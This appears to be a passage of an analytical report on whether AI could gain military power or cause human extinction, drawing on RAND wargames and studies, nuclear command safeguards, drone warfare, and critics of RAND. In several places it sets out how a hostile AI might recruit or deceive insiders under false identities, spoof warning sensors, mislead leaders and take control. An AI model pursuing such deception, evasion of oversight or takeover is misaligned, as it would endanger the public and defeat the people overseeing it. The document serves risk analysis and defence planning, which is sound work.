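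They imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks while other vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Blocking the roads would require only control of ordinary vehicles. Blowing up the tanks would also require explosives, which a software update can't supply, and a person or machine to load them. A heavy vehicle or large drone can kill people by crashing, without explosives, but on a smaller scale.

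The worst case for Vermeer and colleagues is a robot that combines mobility, skilled hands and enough computing power on board to run an AGI. No such robot exists yet, and they say experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. They recommend specialised robots with only the sensors, strength and computing power that each job requires. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. A robot that cannot run a large model on board would need a network connection to receive instructions from one, and its owner could cut that connection.

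Restricting robots to specialised tasks makes them less useful, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. A company that wants one machine to cook, clean and repair things cannot use one that only vacuums. Vermeer and colleagues therefore prefer restrictions that depend on where a robot works, such as keeping even simple ones out of military command centres. They also suggest that robots accept updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and that they carry wireless receivers for an emergency shutdown signal. The second measure works against the first, because every receiver gives attackers another way in. An attacker who could forge the shutdown signal could stop every ambulance and delivery vehicle that obeyed it.

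RAND also ran Robot Insurgency, an exercise about such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, which began in spring 2025. Players took the roles of senior officials advising the American president. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

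The players wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan if they thought China had attacked, but they wanted China's help to contain the AI if they thought it was acting alone. Doing both would be very hard. They also found the government had little ability to shut down particular machines, because it would need the cooperation of the many companies that make and operate them. Many thought an AI that had already spread so widely might be almost impossible to stop.

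That last judgement is not evidence that such an attack could happen, because RAND wrote the attack into the story to test how people would respond if it succeeded. Most of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the fourth run. The results are most useful as a list of missing preparations, such as backup systems for essential services and communications that would still work if an AI had compromised ordinary networks.

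### Air gaps and physical custody

Controlling a company's servers, or even its vehicles, is still much less than controlling a nuclear missile. Governments keep many of their most sensitive military systems behind an air gap, meaning that no network connects them to the outside world. The barrier that failed at OpenAI was much weaker, because its sandboxes relied on software to block internet access and shared a server that was connected to the internet. A truly air-gapped system has no such server to exploit.

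People can still carry software into isolated networks. Around 2009 and 2010, a program called Stuxnet damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. It probably entered on a portable drive that someone brought in, knowingly or not. In 2008, an infected drive also put a malicious program on classified American military networks, and the Pentagon took about 14 months to remove it.

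An air gap therefore cannot keep out an AI that can recruit or deceive an employee, but it makes the attack much harder. The attacker usually cannot see what is happening inside or correct a mistake, so the software has to work without further help. The United States and Israel, which most likely created Stuxnet, reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. An AI would need equally good information about the target, and perhaps its own copy of the equipment. A well-placed insider might supply both but would have to take repeated risks.

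Physical custody is a separate obstacle. Warheads are kept under guard, in storage or on missiles, submarines and aircraft, and some countries store many of their warheads apart from the missiles that would carry them. An AI could not move a warhead out of a bunker through network access alone. It would need people with the right keys and vehicles to help it knowingly or to believe a false order.

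Guards and crews can make mistakes even when nobody is deceiving them. In 2007, the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because staff had not checked which missiles carried real warheads. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. An AI that could alter inventory records might deliberately cause a similar error. But the missiles never left the Air Force's control, and many more people would have had to fail before anyone else could obtain them.

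### Who can order a launch

People who have a nuclear weapon may not be able to use it. In 1962, the United States began fitting coded locks to some of its weapons so that the people holding them could not set them off without authorisation. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, but crews must verify the order, and no single officer can fire a land-based missile. British submarine crews, however, do not need a code from London to fire their missiles, so Britain relies more on the crews' discipline.

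Requiring several people to act together is a strong defence against recruitment. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time until it has all the insiders it needs, and the first person to report it ends the plan. If each person has a probability *p* of agreeing and *q* of reporting the approach, and otherwise does nothing, the AI recruits *k* insiders before anyone reports it with probability

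(*p* / (*p* + *q*))^*k*

The table assumes that 4% of people would report the approach.

| Insiders needed | 1% would agree | 3% would agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 43% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3% |

Tripling the share of people who agree roughly doubles the chance of recruiting one insider, but it makes recruiting four about 20 times as likely. A much more persuasive AI would therefore considerably weaken the safeguard of requiring several people, though it would still help. The AI could improve its chances by using a different false identity for each approach, so that one person's report would not expose the other approaches.

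Deception is more dangerous than recruitment because a single lie can fool everyone at once. Two officers who would never agree to start a war might both obey a false order that appeared genuine. Authentication codes exist to prevent this, so an AI would have to steal them or corrupt the system that issues them. It could instead convince a president that an enemy attack was under way. If the president then ordered a launch, the order would be genuine, so the locks would not block it and the crews would carry it out.

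False warnings have occurred several times. In November 1979, a training program made American computers display a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. An AI that planned its deception would presumably avoid such an obvious flaw. But to be convincing, it would have to falsify several kinds of sensor at once and keep officials from learning the truth by telephone or from another government. Leaders might have only minutes to decide, so the best protection is a force that can survive an attack, which would let them wait for proof.

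### Promises of human control

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Russia did not join either statement.

These promises limit the authority that governments give to AI, but they don't stop an AI from taking access without permission. No inspector can check whether a country is keeping its promise, and a later government could abandon it. The words "human control" also leave room for AI to influence the decision. If AI systems interpret the radar data, summarise the intelligence and list the options, a president may make the final choice from information that no person has checked. The American commitment of 2022 handles this better because it covers actions critical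 to informing the president's decision as well as those that carry it out.

Sienicki and Sienicki say human reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. A nuclear crisis could leave a president short of time and information, and a deceptive AI would try to reduce both further. Keeping some warning systems and communications independent of AI would protect the decision better than promising that a person will make it.

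### Conventional weapons

Most other weapons have weaker protection. Small military drones usually have no equivalent of a presidential code, and many receive orders by radio. In 2011, Iran captured an American stealth drone and said it had taken over the controls. American officials blamed a malfunction. A hijacked drone may have only one or two missiles, and soldiers must reload it before it can attack again. An attacker could do serious damage with weapons already loaded, but would soon need cooperative crews.

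A military could also give an AI control of its weapons. Commanders want to react faster than their opponents, and enemy jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so militaries have a strong reason to let drones choose their own targets. The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not require a person to approve every attack. An AI with this authority would not have to break through an air gap or recruit an insider. The soldiers who fuelled and loaded its weapons would be doing their jobs, and might have no reason to stop until it chose a target they recognised as wrong.

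## From a weapon to an effective military force

Fueling and loading a drone is only a small part of the work needed to use it in war. Mechanics repair it, instructors train its crew, convoys bring its ammunition, and officers decide which targets are worth hitting. An AI system that had built or stolen an excellent weapon would need all of this too, unless the weapon was good enough to win the war before supply and training mattered. Some AI forecasters expect such weapons, but many scholars of war are doubtful.

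### Supply, training and doctrine

An American M1 tank carries about 500 gallons of fuel, enough for roughly 265 miles. A hundred of them need about 19,000 gallons to move 100 miles. Carrying that much fuel takes eight army fuel trucks, which need drivers, guards and a usable road. Computers are good at planning such movements. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US military scheduled shipments with an early AI program called DART. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, report a claim by the research agency DARPA that DART alone had repaid 30 years of investment in AI. A superintelligence would presumably plan better, but its plans would still depend on there being fuel in the depots.

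Training and doctrine determine what an army does with its equipment. Doctrine is the set of methods an army teaches all its units so that they can fight together. The political scientist Stephen Biddle calls the way an army uses its forces "force employment". The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* explains that Biddle's book *Military Power* (2004) treats force employment as the key to success in battle, ahead of technology or superior numbers. Good weapons do not protect an army that stands in the open. Biddle argues that since 1918, well-trained armies have survived enormous firepower by spreading out, using cover, and moving in small groups while other troops fire to force the enemy to take cover.

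New weapons often require armed forces to change their methods, and many forces fail to do so. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or requires major organisational change. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required such change. Britain had the first ones at the end of the First World War, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had become better at using them. Britain understood the technology, but for most of the period between the wars the air force controlled the navy's aircraft and had other priorities.

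An army of robots would avoid part of this difficulty. The robots would have no careers to protect, and a lesson one machine learned could reach all the others overnight. An AI that depended on human soldiers would have to retrain them, and their officers might resist.

### Wonder weapons and the Gulf War

RAND uses the term "wonder weapon" for a suddenly acquired capability that gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a US Senate subcommittee an example from work with Joel Predd. An AI might become so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems that one cyberattack would completely disable an enemy's ability to respond with its own. RAND does not claim to have found such a weapon. Mitre recommended that the government look for pathways to one, and cited Horowitz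 for the view that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is much more confident. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that billions of automated scientists and engineers would fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares the result to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

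Biddle (1996) had studied the same war in detail in *Victory Misunderstood* and reached a different conclusion. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing that preceded the ground attack, and many of their crews fought. At 73 Easting, a stretch of desert named after a line on the map, three American cavalry troops attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. The Iraqis kept shooting as American tanks passed within a few hundred metres, and they counterattacked after dark. They lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle.

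Superior tanks are only part of the explanation. The US Marines also fought Iraqi armoured divisions, mostly in a 1960s model without the army's new armour, guns or heat-sensing sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes exposed the defenders to the new weapons. For example, the Iraqis heaped loose sand in front of their vehicles, which marked their positions without stopping a shell, and they posted few lookouts to warn of an attack. A more skilful defender would have inflicted far heavier losses. But many armies have been as unskilled as Iraq's without losing so badly, so the technology mattered too.

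The political scientist John Mueller puts even more weight on Iraqi weakness. In *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), he argues that the war mainly showed how easy it is to overrun an enemy without effective defences, tactics, morale or leadership. The fighting at 73 Easting suggests that the Republican Guard, at least, did not lack morale. On either account, the Gulf War is a poor guide to what a similar technological lead would achieve against a competent army.

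Another weakness of Aschenbrenner's comparison is that the coalition's troops already had the equipment that gave them their lead. The M1 tank and the F-117 stealth aircraft date from the 1970s, and by 1991 their crews had trained with them for years. A country that gets superintelligence first has a lead in thinking, which becomes a lead in equipment only after somebody has tested, built and distributed the weapons. Aschenbrenner expects fast-multiplying robot factories to make this happen quickly, so his military forecast depends on his industrial one, although his cyberattack scenario depends much less on factories.

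### Opponents who adapt

Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of its battles. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so no plan works every time. Germany's 1940 attack on France succeeded brilliantly, but French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had recognised the plan sooner. An AI might pick the best available gamble, but Weisiger points out that it could still lose.

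He also argues that the rate of supply would limit what an AI's army could do. When firepower is overwhelming, defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AI that could simulate the battle accurately might find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but it would still lose a lot of equipment. Any system that gave one side an advantage would also become the other side's main target, so the AI's army would need constant replacements.

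Drone warfare in Ukraine is the best current test of these claims. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. The planned purchase works out to about 12,000 drones a day, or 12 for each kilometre of the roughly 1,000-kilometre front. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of these small drones failed to reach their targets. Even so, they estimated that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment.

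Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly found ways to counter each other's drones. Both began to jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Russia then took the lead in drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Soldiers responded by stretching nets over roads, a defence that needs no electronics. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that frontline commanders thought Russia had probably moved slightly ahead in drone innovation. Ground combat robots had been less successful than hoped, except for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded.

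Ukraine soon regained the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (2026) largely credits expanded drone operations for the 78 square miles that Ukraine retook in five days that February. By then the drones could hit targets 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, which forced Russia to spend more on protecting its supply lines. SpaceX had also just cut Russian units off from its Starlink satellite internet, and the Institute for the Study of War, which maps the front, thought the Ukrainians were exploiting the disruption. The gain was small compared with the roughly 45,000 square miles of Ukraine that Russia held, which would take about eight years to recover at that pace.

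This record mostly supports Weisiger. Bolton and Nagl, in *Innovation and Adaptation* (2026), describe the fighting of 2024 as inconclusive, with minimal territorial gains despite greater losses of life and equipment than any in Europe since the Second World War. They think the war has repeatedly confirmed the value of mission command, in which commanders set a goal and let their subordinates decide how to reach it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that drones have changed Ukraine's doctrine, the structure of its forces and the relationship between its factories and the front, and warns against dismissing them as a poor country's substitute for better weapons.

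But Ukraine also provides evidence that making weapons smarter can partly substitute for making more of them. In a March 2025 report for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight could raise its success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would give five times as many hits from the same number of drones.

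Adaptation also protects an opponent only if it can keep up. Russia and Ukraine have similar skills and have had years to learn. Suppose instead that one side fielded a new weapon every month and the other needed six months to counter each one. The slower side would always face about six weapons it could not yet counter. Weisiger accepts that the gap between armies that use AI well and those unprepared for it would grow. He expects much smaller gains against an advanced military, partly because many benefits of faster decisions would be available well before AGI. An attacker fielding a new weapon every month would also have to change its production lines that often.

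Victory on the battlefield may not give the winner what it wanted. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, though not for lack of military strength. People who suspected that an AI was writing the occupier's messages might resist even harder. This is a strong reason to doubt that conquest would be easy, because a conqueror needs obedience. It applies less to an attacker that wants only to destroy, since it would not have to govern anyone.

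### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model in 1914 of how numbers and quality combine in battle. Suppose one side has *A* units, each of which destroys enemy units at rate *a*. The other has *B* units with rate *b*. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that the quantity

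*aA*² − *bB*²

stays the same throughout the battle. The first side wins if this quantity is positive, and the second side wins if it is negative. A force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

If the first side's units are four times as effective, the two sides are evenly matched when 4*A*² = *B*², or *B* = 2*A*, so this advantage offsets an enemy only twice as numerous. A force outnumbered ten to one would need units 100 times as effective. The fivefold improvement in drone accuracy that Bondar describes would offset an enemy with about 2.2 times as many drones.

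The table shows what happens when 1,000 advanced machines, each four times as effective as an ordinary one, fight to the end.

| Ordinary machines | Winner | Winner's survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Advanced | 661 |
| 2,000 | Neither | 0 |
| 3,000 | Ordinary | 2,236 |
| 3,000, in three separate groups of 1,000 | Advanced | 500 |

In the last row, the advanced machines fight the three groups one after another. With the same weapons as in the row above, they win with half their force intact instead of facing certain defeat. This is probably the best argument that intelligence can make up for numbers. A superior commander could keep attacking isolated parts of the enemy's force, as long as the enemy did not realise this and bring its forces together.

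The law assumes that every unit can shoot at every enemy unit, that everyone switches immediately from a destroyed target to a new one, and that nobody retreats, hides or receives reinforcements. If soldiers fire into an area without seeing their targets, or must fight one at a time, as in a narrow street, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. A force outnumbered four to one can then match its enemy if its units are four times as effective. Real armies usually retreat or surrender long before all their soldiers are dead.

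The Battle of 73 Easting shows how far real battles can depart from the square law. One of the three American troops had 21 armoured vehicles. If the other two were the same size, 63 American vehicles destroyed 113 Iraqi ones and lost one to enemy fire. Under the square law, each American vehicle would have to be about 100 times as effective as an Iraqi one. More plausibly, most Iraqi crews could not see what was shooting at them in a sandstorm, and the Americans met them a few at a time. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, groups Lanchester's theory with methods that compare weapons rather than those that examine tactics, skill and leadership. The law is a useful warning that a small, excellent force has a harder task than its quality suggests, but it can't predict who would win a war.

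### Finding and disabling nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons allow even a badly outmatched country to punish an invader. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Such a country relies for protection on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy has attacked first. An AI that could remove that ability would change the balance of power more than any drone.

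Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would do so. He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers that countries hide on land, and tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces from within. He also thinks robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Hiding sometimes failed even during the Cold War, when the United States tracked many Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed.

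In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate an attacker's chance of disarming a well-prepared country. The attacker would have to destroy the country's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. Few leaders would risk their cities without a good estimate of the chance of success.

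The defender can also make the search harder. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining sensor data well enough for a successful first strike may be beyond any computer. Decoys multiply the number of targets. In 1979, the United States planned to move 200 missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters. An enemy that could not tell which shelters were occupied would have had to destroy all of them, or 23 for each missile. The government later dropped the plan, partly because of its cost and local opposition.

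Fearon's argument is strongest for countries with large and varied forces. Britain relies entirely on submarines and usually has only one on patrol. An attacker that found and destroyed that submarine, along with those in port, would disarm the country. A breakthrough in detecting submarines could therefore threaten Britain long before it threatened the United States or Russia. Britain might respond by keeping more submarines at sea or adding another way to deliver its warheads, but either would take years.

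In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on trucks and attacked several air bases. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* lists destroying nuclear-capable bombers on the ground among the things such drones can now do. A country with no nuclear weapons had damaged part of the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but the planning took about a year and a half, the bombers stood in the open, and the attack did not hit Russia's submarines or missile silos. Fearon cites the operation as evidence that a country facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle in its nuclear weapons instead.

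Missile defence would have to be nearly perfect to protect cities from a nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles, more than half of them slow drones. A defence that performed equally well against 300 nuclear warheads would let three through, enough to destroy three cities. When Iran fired several hundred faster ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025, dozens got past the defences.

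An attacker might instead disable the systems that commanders use to give orders. Fearon answers that countries can isolate those systems from other networks more strictly, and that a cyberattack would probably disable them only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their government. In Britain, for example, each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the state.

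Fearon admits that none of these answers would help against an AI that could control the minds of leaders and officers, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be far from the biggest problem. He also objects to debates in which one side is allowed to give the AI any power that physics allows, because no defence could then be good enough. This is a fair objection to arguments for wonder weapons, but his conclusion assumes that a threatened country notices the danger and has time to respond.

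Elsewhere in the same collection, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage warn that a country might attack first if it feared, even mistakenly, that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend reducing that fear by making a country's AI industry resilient, much as the superpowers stabilised their rivalry in the Cold War. Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous than autonomous weapons alone. They doubt that autonomous weapons could kill a million people in the near term, because of their cost and the limits on production.

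### Cheap prediction and human judgement

Commanders have always wanted better predictions of things like where the enemy is and what it will do next. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easy, which raises the value of the two things prediction depends on, good data and judgement. By judgement they mean deciding what matters and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

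Suppose an AI reports that a truck is probably carrying missiles. If a correct strike brings a benefit *b* and a mistaken one does harm *h*, the commander should strike only if the probability that the AI is right exceeds

*h* / (*b* + *h*)

If a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good, the commander needs 90% confidence. If it is 99 times as bad, perhaps because the truck may be full of refugees, the commander needs 99%. A better AI can raise the confidence from 90% to 99%, but somebody still has to decide how bad a mistake would be compared with a success, and has to do so much more often if the AI examines a thousand trucks a day.

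Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to help most with tasks such as logistics, where data are plentiful and people agree on what counts as success, and least with strategy. They also predict that opponents will attack the data and confuse the people who interpret them. Both sides in Ukraine already do this with inflatable and wooden copies of their weapons.

They were writing about systems that predict, but language models have since begun to recommend actions and give reasons for them. A superintelligence would by definition predict the consequences of a strike better than people can. It could also propose a value for *h*, and a busy commander might accept it. Their argument gives states a good reason to keep people in charge of such choices, but states may not do so.

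Current models also show uneven judgement about nuclear war. Early in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a smaller, battlefield nuclear weapon in 95% of the crises. No real lives were at stake, so the result is weak evidence of what the models would do in a real crisis, but it is a reason not to let them decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

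### When the owner already has an army

Most of these obstacles apply to an AI acting alone. If a major government owned a superintelligence, it could improve the plans of an army that already had weapons, trained crews, fuel depots and launch codes. The important question would then be how much authority the government gave the superintelligence.

Governments already delegate some decisions to machines when people would be too slow to make them. Maas and colleagues note that dozens of countries have for years used automatic guns to defend ships against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that appears 10 kilometres away leaves about 33 seconds to react. These guns choose only among objects rushing towards the ship, which is a much narrower authority than choosing targets for a whole campaign.

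In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the US military and intelligence agencies were using its Claude models extensively for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though Claude's exact role was unclear. In March, *The Washington Post* reported that a targeting system that included Claude had suggested hundreds of targets for the American attack on Iran, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates.

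People still approved the strikes, but approval can become a formality. American forces said they had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have about 43 seconds for each. More reviewers would allow more time per target, and planners had chosen many of the targets in advance. But a commander who wanted to use the AI's full speed would have a reason to shorten each review.

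In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed the terms on which the military could use Claude. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day be essential to national defence. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. It said it had no plans for either disputed use and that a private company should not decide how the military operates. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

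OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety systems and have its own security-cleared staff involved. The wording it published allowed all lawful uses, but barred the military from letting the AI independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit is therefore only as strict as those rules. The main one is the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

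## Whether an AI could kill everyone: the RAND analysis and its critics

An attacker that wants to kill everyone does not have to govern a conquered people, but it has to reach those a conqueror could ignore, such as people on remote islands. In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of whether an AI could kill everyone.

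Vermeer, who also worked on RAND's study of hijacked robots, explains the method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team imagined an AI trying to exterminate humanity and asked only whether it could succeed. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people commonly regard as threats to the whole species. They did not count a disaster as extinction if enough people survived to rebuild the population.

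The RAND researchers hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but it would not be proved by a failure to find one among three methods. "Conclusively" also sets a high standard that an attack with a good chance of working might not meet.

### Nuclear war, disease and warming

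For the nuclear case, the team assumed an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. This assumption favours the attacker, because armed forces had fewer than 4,000 of them deployed in 2025. Even the full arsenal amounts to one warhead for roughly every 12,000 square kilometres of land, an area larger than Jamaica. The team concluded that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that the fallout could not contaminate all the world's farmland.

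Famine would probably kill more people than the explosions. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. That would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave about 3 billion people alive.

The RAND team took disease more seriously. Vermeer writes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He also thinks somebody could probably design a combination of diseases that killed nearly everyone infected. Whether humanity survived would then depend on people who never caught them. If a fraction *f* of a population *N* becomes infected and a fraction *d* of those people die, the number of survivors is

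*N*(1 − *fd*)

If one in a thousand of the world's 8 billion people avoids infection, 8 million survive even when *d* is 100%. Making the disease deadlier can't reduce that number, so the attacker would have to reach the people who had isolated themselves.

Isolation protected American Samoa during the influenza pandemic of 1918. It closed its ports and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa admitted an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people. But remote places are safe only while they stay cut off. COVID reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020, and many isolated communities need regular deliveries of fuel or medicine. The 800,000 survivors in Vermeer's example might also be scattered, with only about 100 in a city that once had a million people.

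According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team could neither establish that disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. An AI would have to overcome the laboratory obstacles to making the disease, spread it, and then hunt down the survivors. By then the power stations and data centres it ran on would almost certainly have shut down, because the people who operated them would be dead or in hiding.

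For the third case, the team concluded that ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The world produces more plastic than that each year, but making that much gas would still take an enormous industry.

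Such an industry would be hard to hide. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. At that rate, releasing 300 million tonnes would take about 23,000 years. If an attacker stored the gas and released it all at once, air measurements would give no warning, but inspectors could still notice the factories, raw materials and storage tanks.

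The Sociable reports that the team nevertheless called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but found it unclear what part an AI would play. A government with a large chemical industry could attempt the same thing without AI. The results are therefore more mixed than the hypothesis suggests. One method seems insufficient, the team could not rule out another, and a third could work if somebody managed to build the necessary industry.

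An attacker could also combine methods. The RAND team notes that a disease would not have to kill 99% of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where the survivors lived. A small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. These points especially weaken the conclusion about nuclear weapons, because the team had mainly asked whether those weapons could cause extinction on their own.

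### The four requirements

The team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the aim of killing everyone;
2. control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. The first is not an ability. Greater intelligence would directly improve only the third, persuasion and deception, and the AI would still need some way to reach people. The second is mostly physical and organisational. Software skill can help an AI take over a chemical plant's computers, but only if the plant already exists. The fourth is almost entirely physical, because it depends on robots that can do repairs.

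In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) treats as its own milestone a strong version of the fourth requirement, which is a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. In her debate with Lee, she imagines that a plague one day kills every human. A self-sufficient AI population would have the factories, mines and robots to carry on.

But an attacker might not need to be self-sufficient in this sense. An AI that did not care about its own survival would only have to outlast the last people, perhaps with stored parts and a few working power plants. In the warming case it might not have to do even that, because the gas would remain in the air after the computers stopped. According to The Sociable, the RAND team's list of minimum capabilities for that case includes large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction, but not survival without people.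 The fourth requirement therefore matters most when killing everyone would require hunting survivors for a long time.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, replied to RAND the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that people usually seize power by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and rarely by killing everyone they want to rule. An AI that took control this way could kill people later, by any method and as slowly as it liked.

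The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, with about 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered. By this estimate, the attacker had to kill only about 0.01% of the population to gain control.

That figure leaves out the German army, which had been fighting inside the country for four days and was ready to occupy it. In the following months, German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, or about 0.08% of the population, but Britain did not surrender, and Germany had no army there to enforce its demands. The comparison suggests that an AI would need some force on the ground, or people who obeyed it, to turn a frightening attack into control.

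The Observatory suggests that an AI might get such people by manipulating news and social media until few wanted to resist, or by stealing money from banks and hiring whoever it needed. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI wouldn't need superintelligence. Systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources, which would give them the advantage if they acted together. But copying a program doesn't create those resources, so this argument depends on people having already handed over a large part of the economy to AI.

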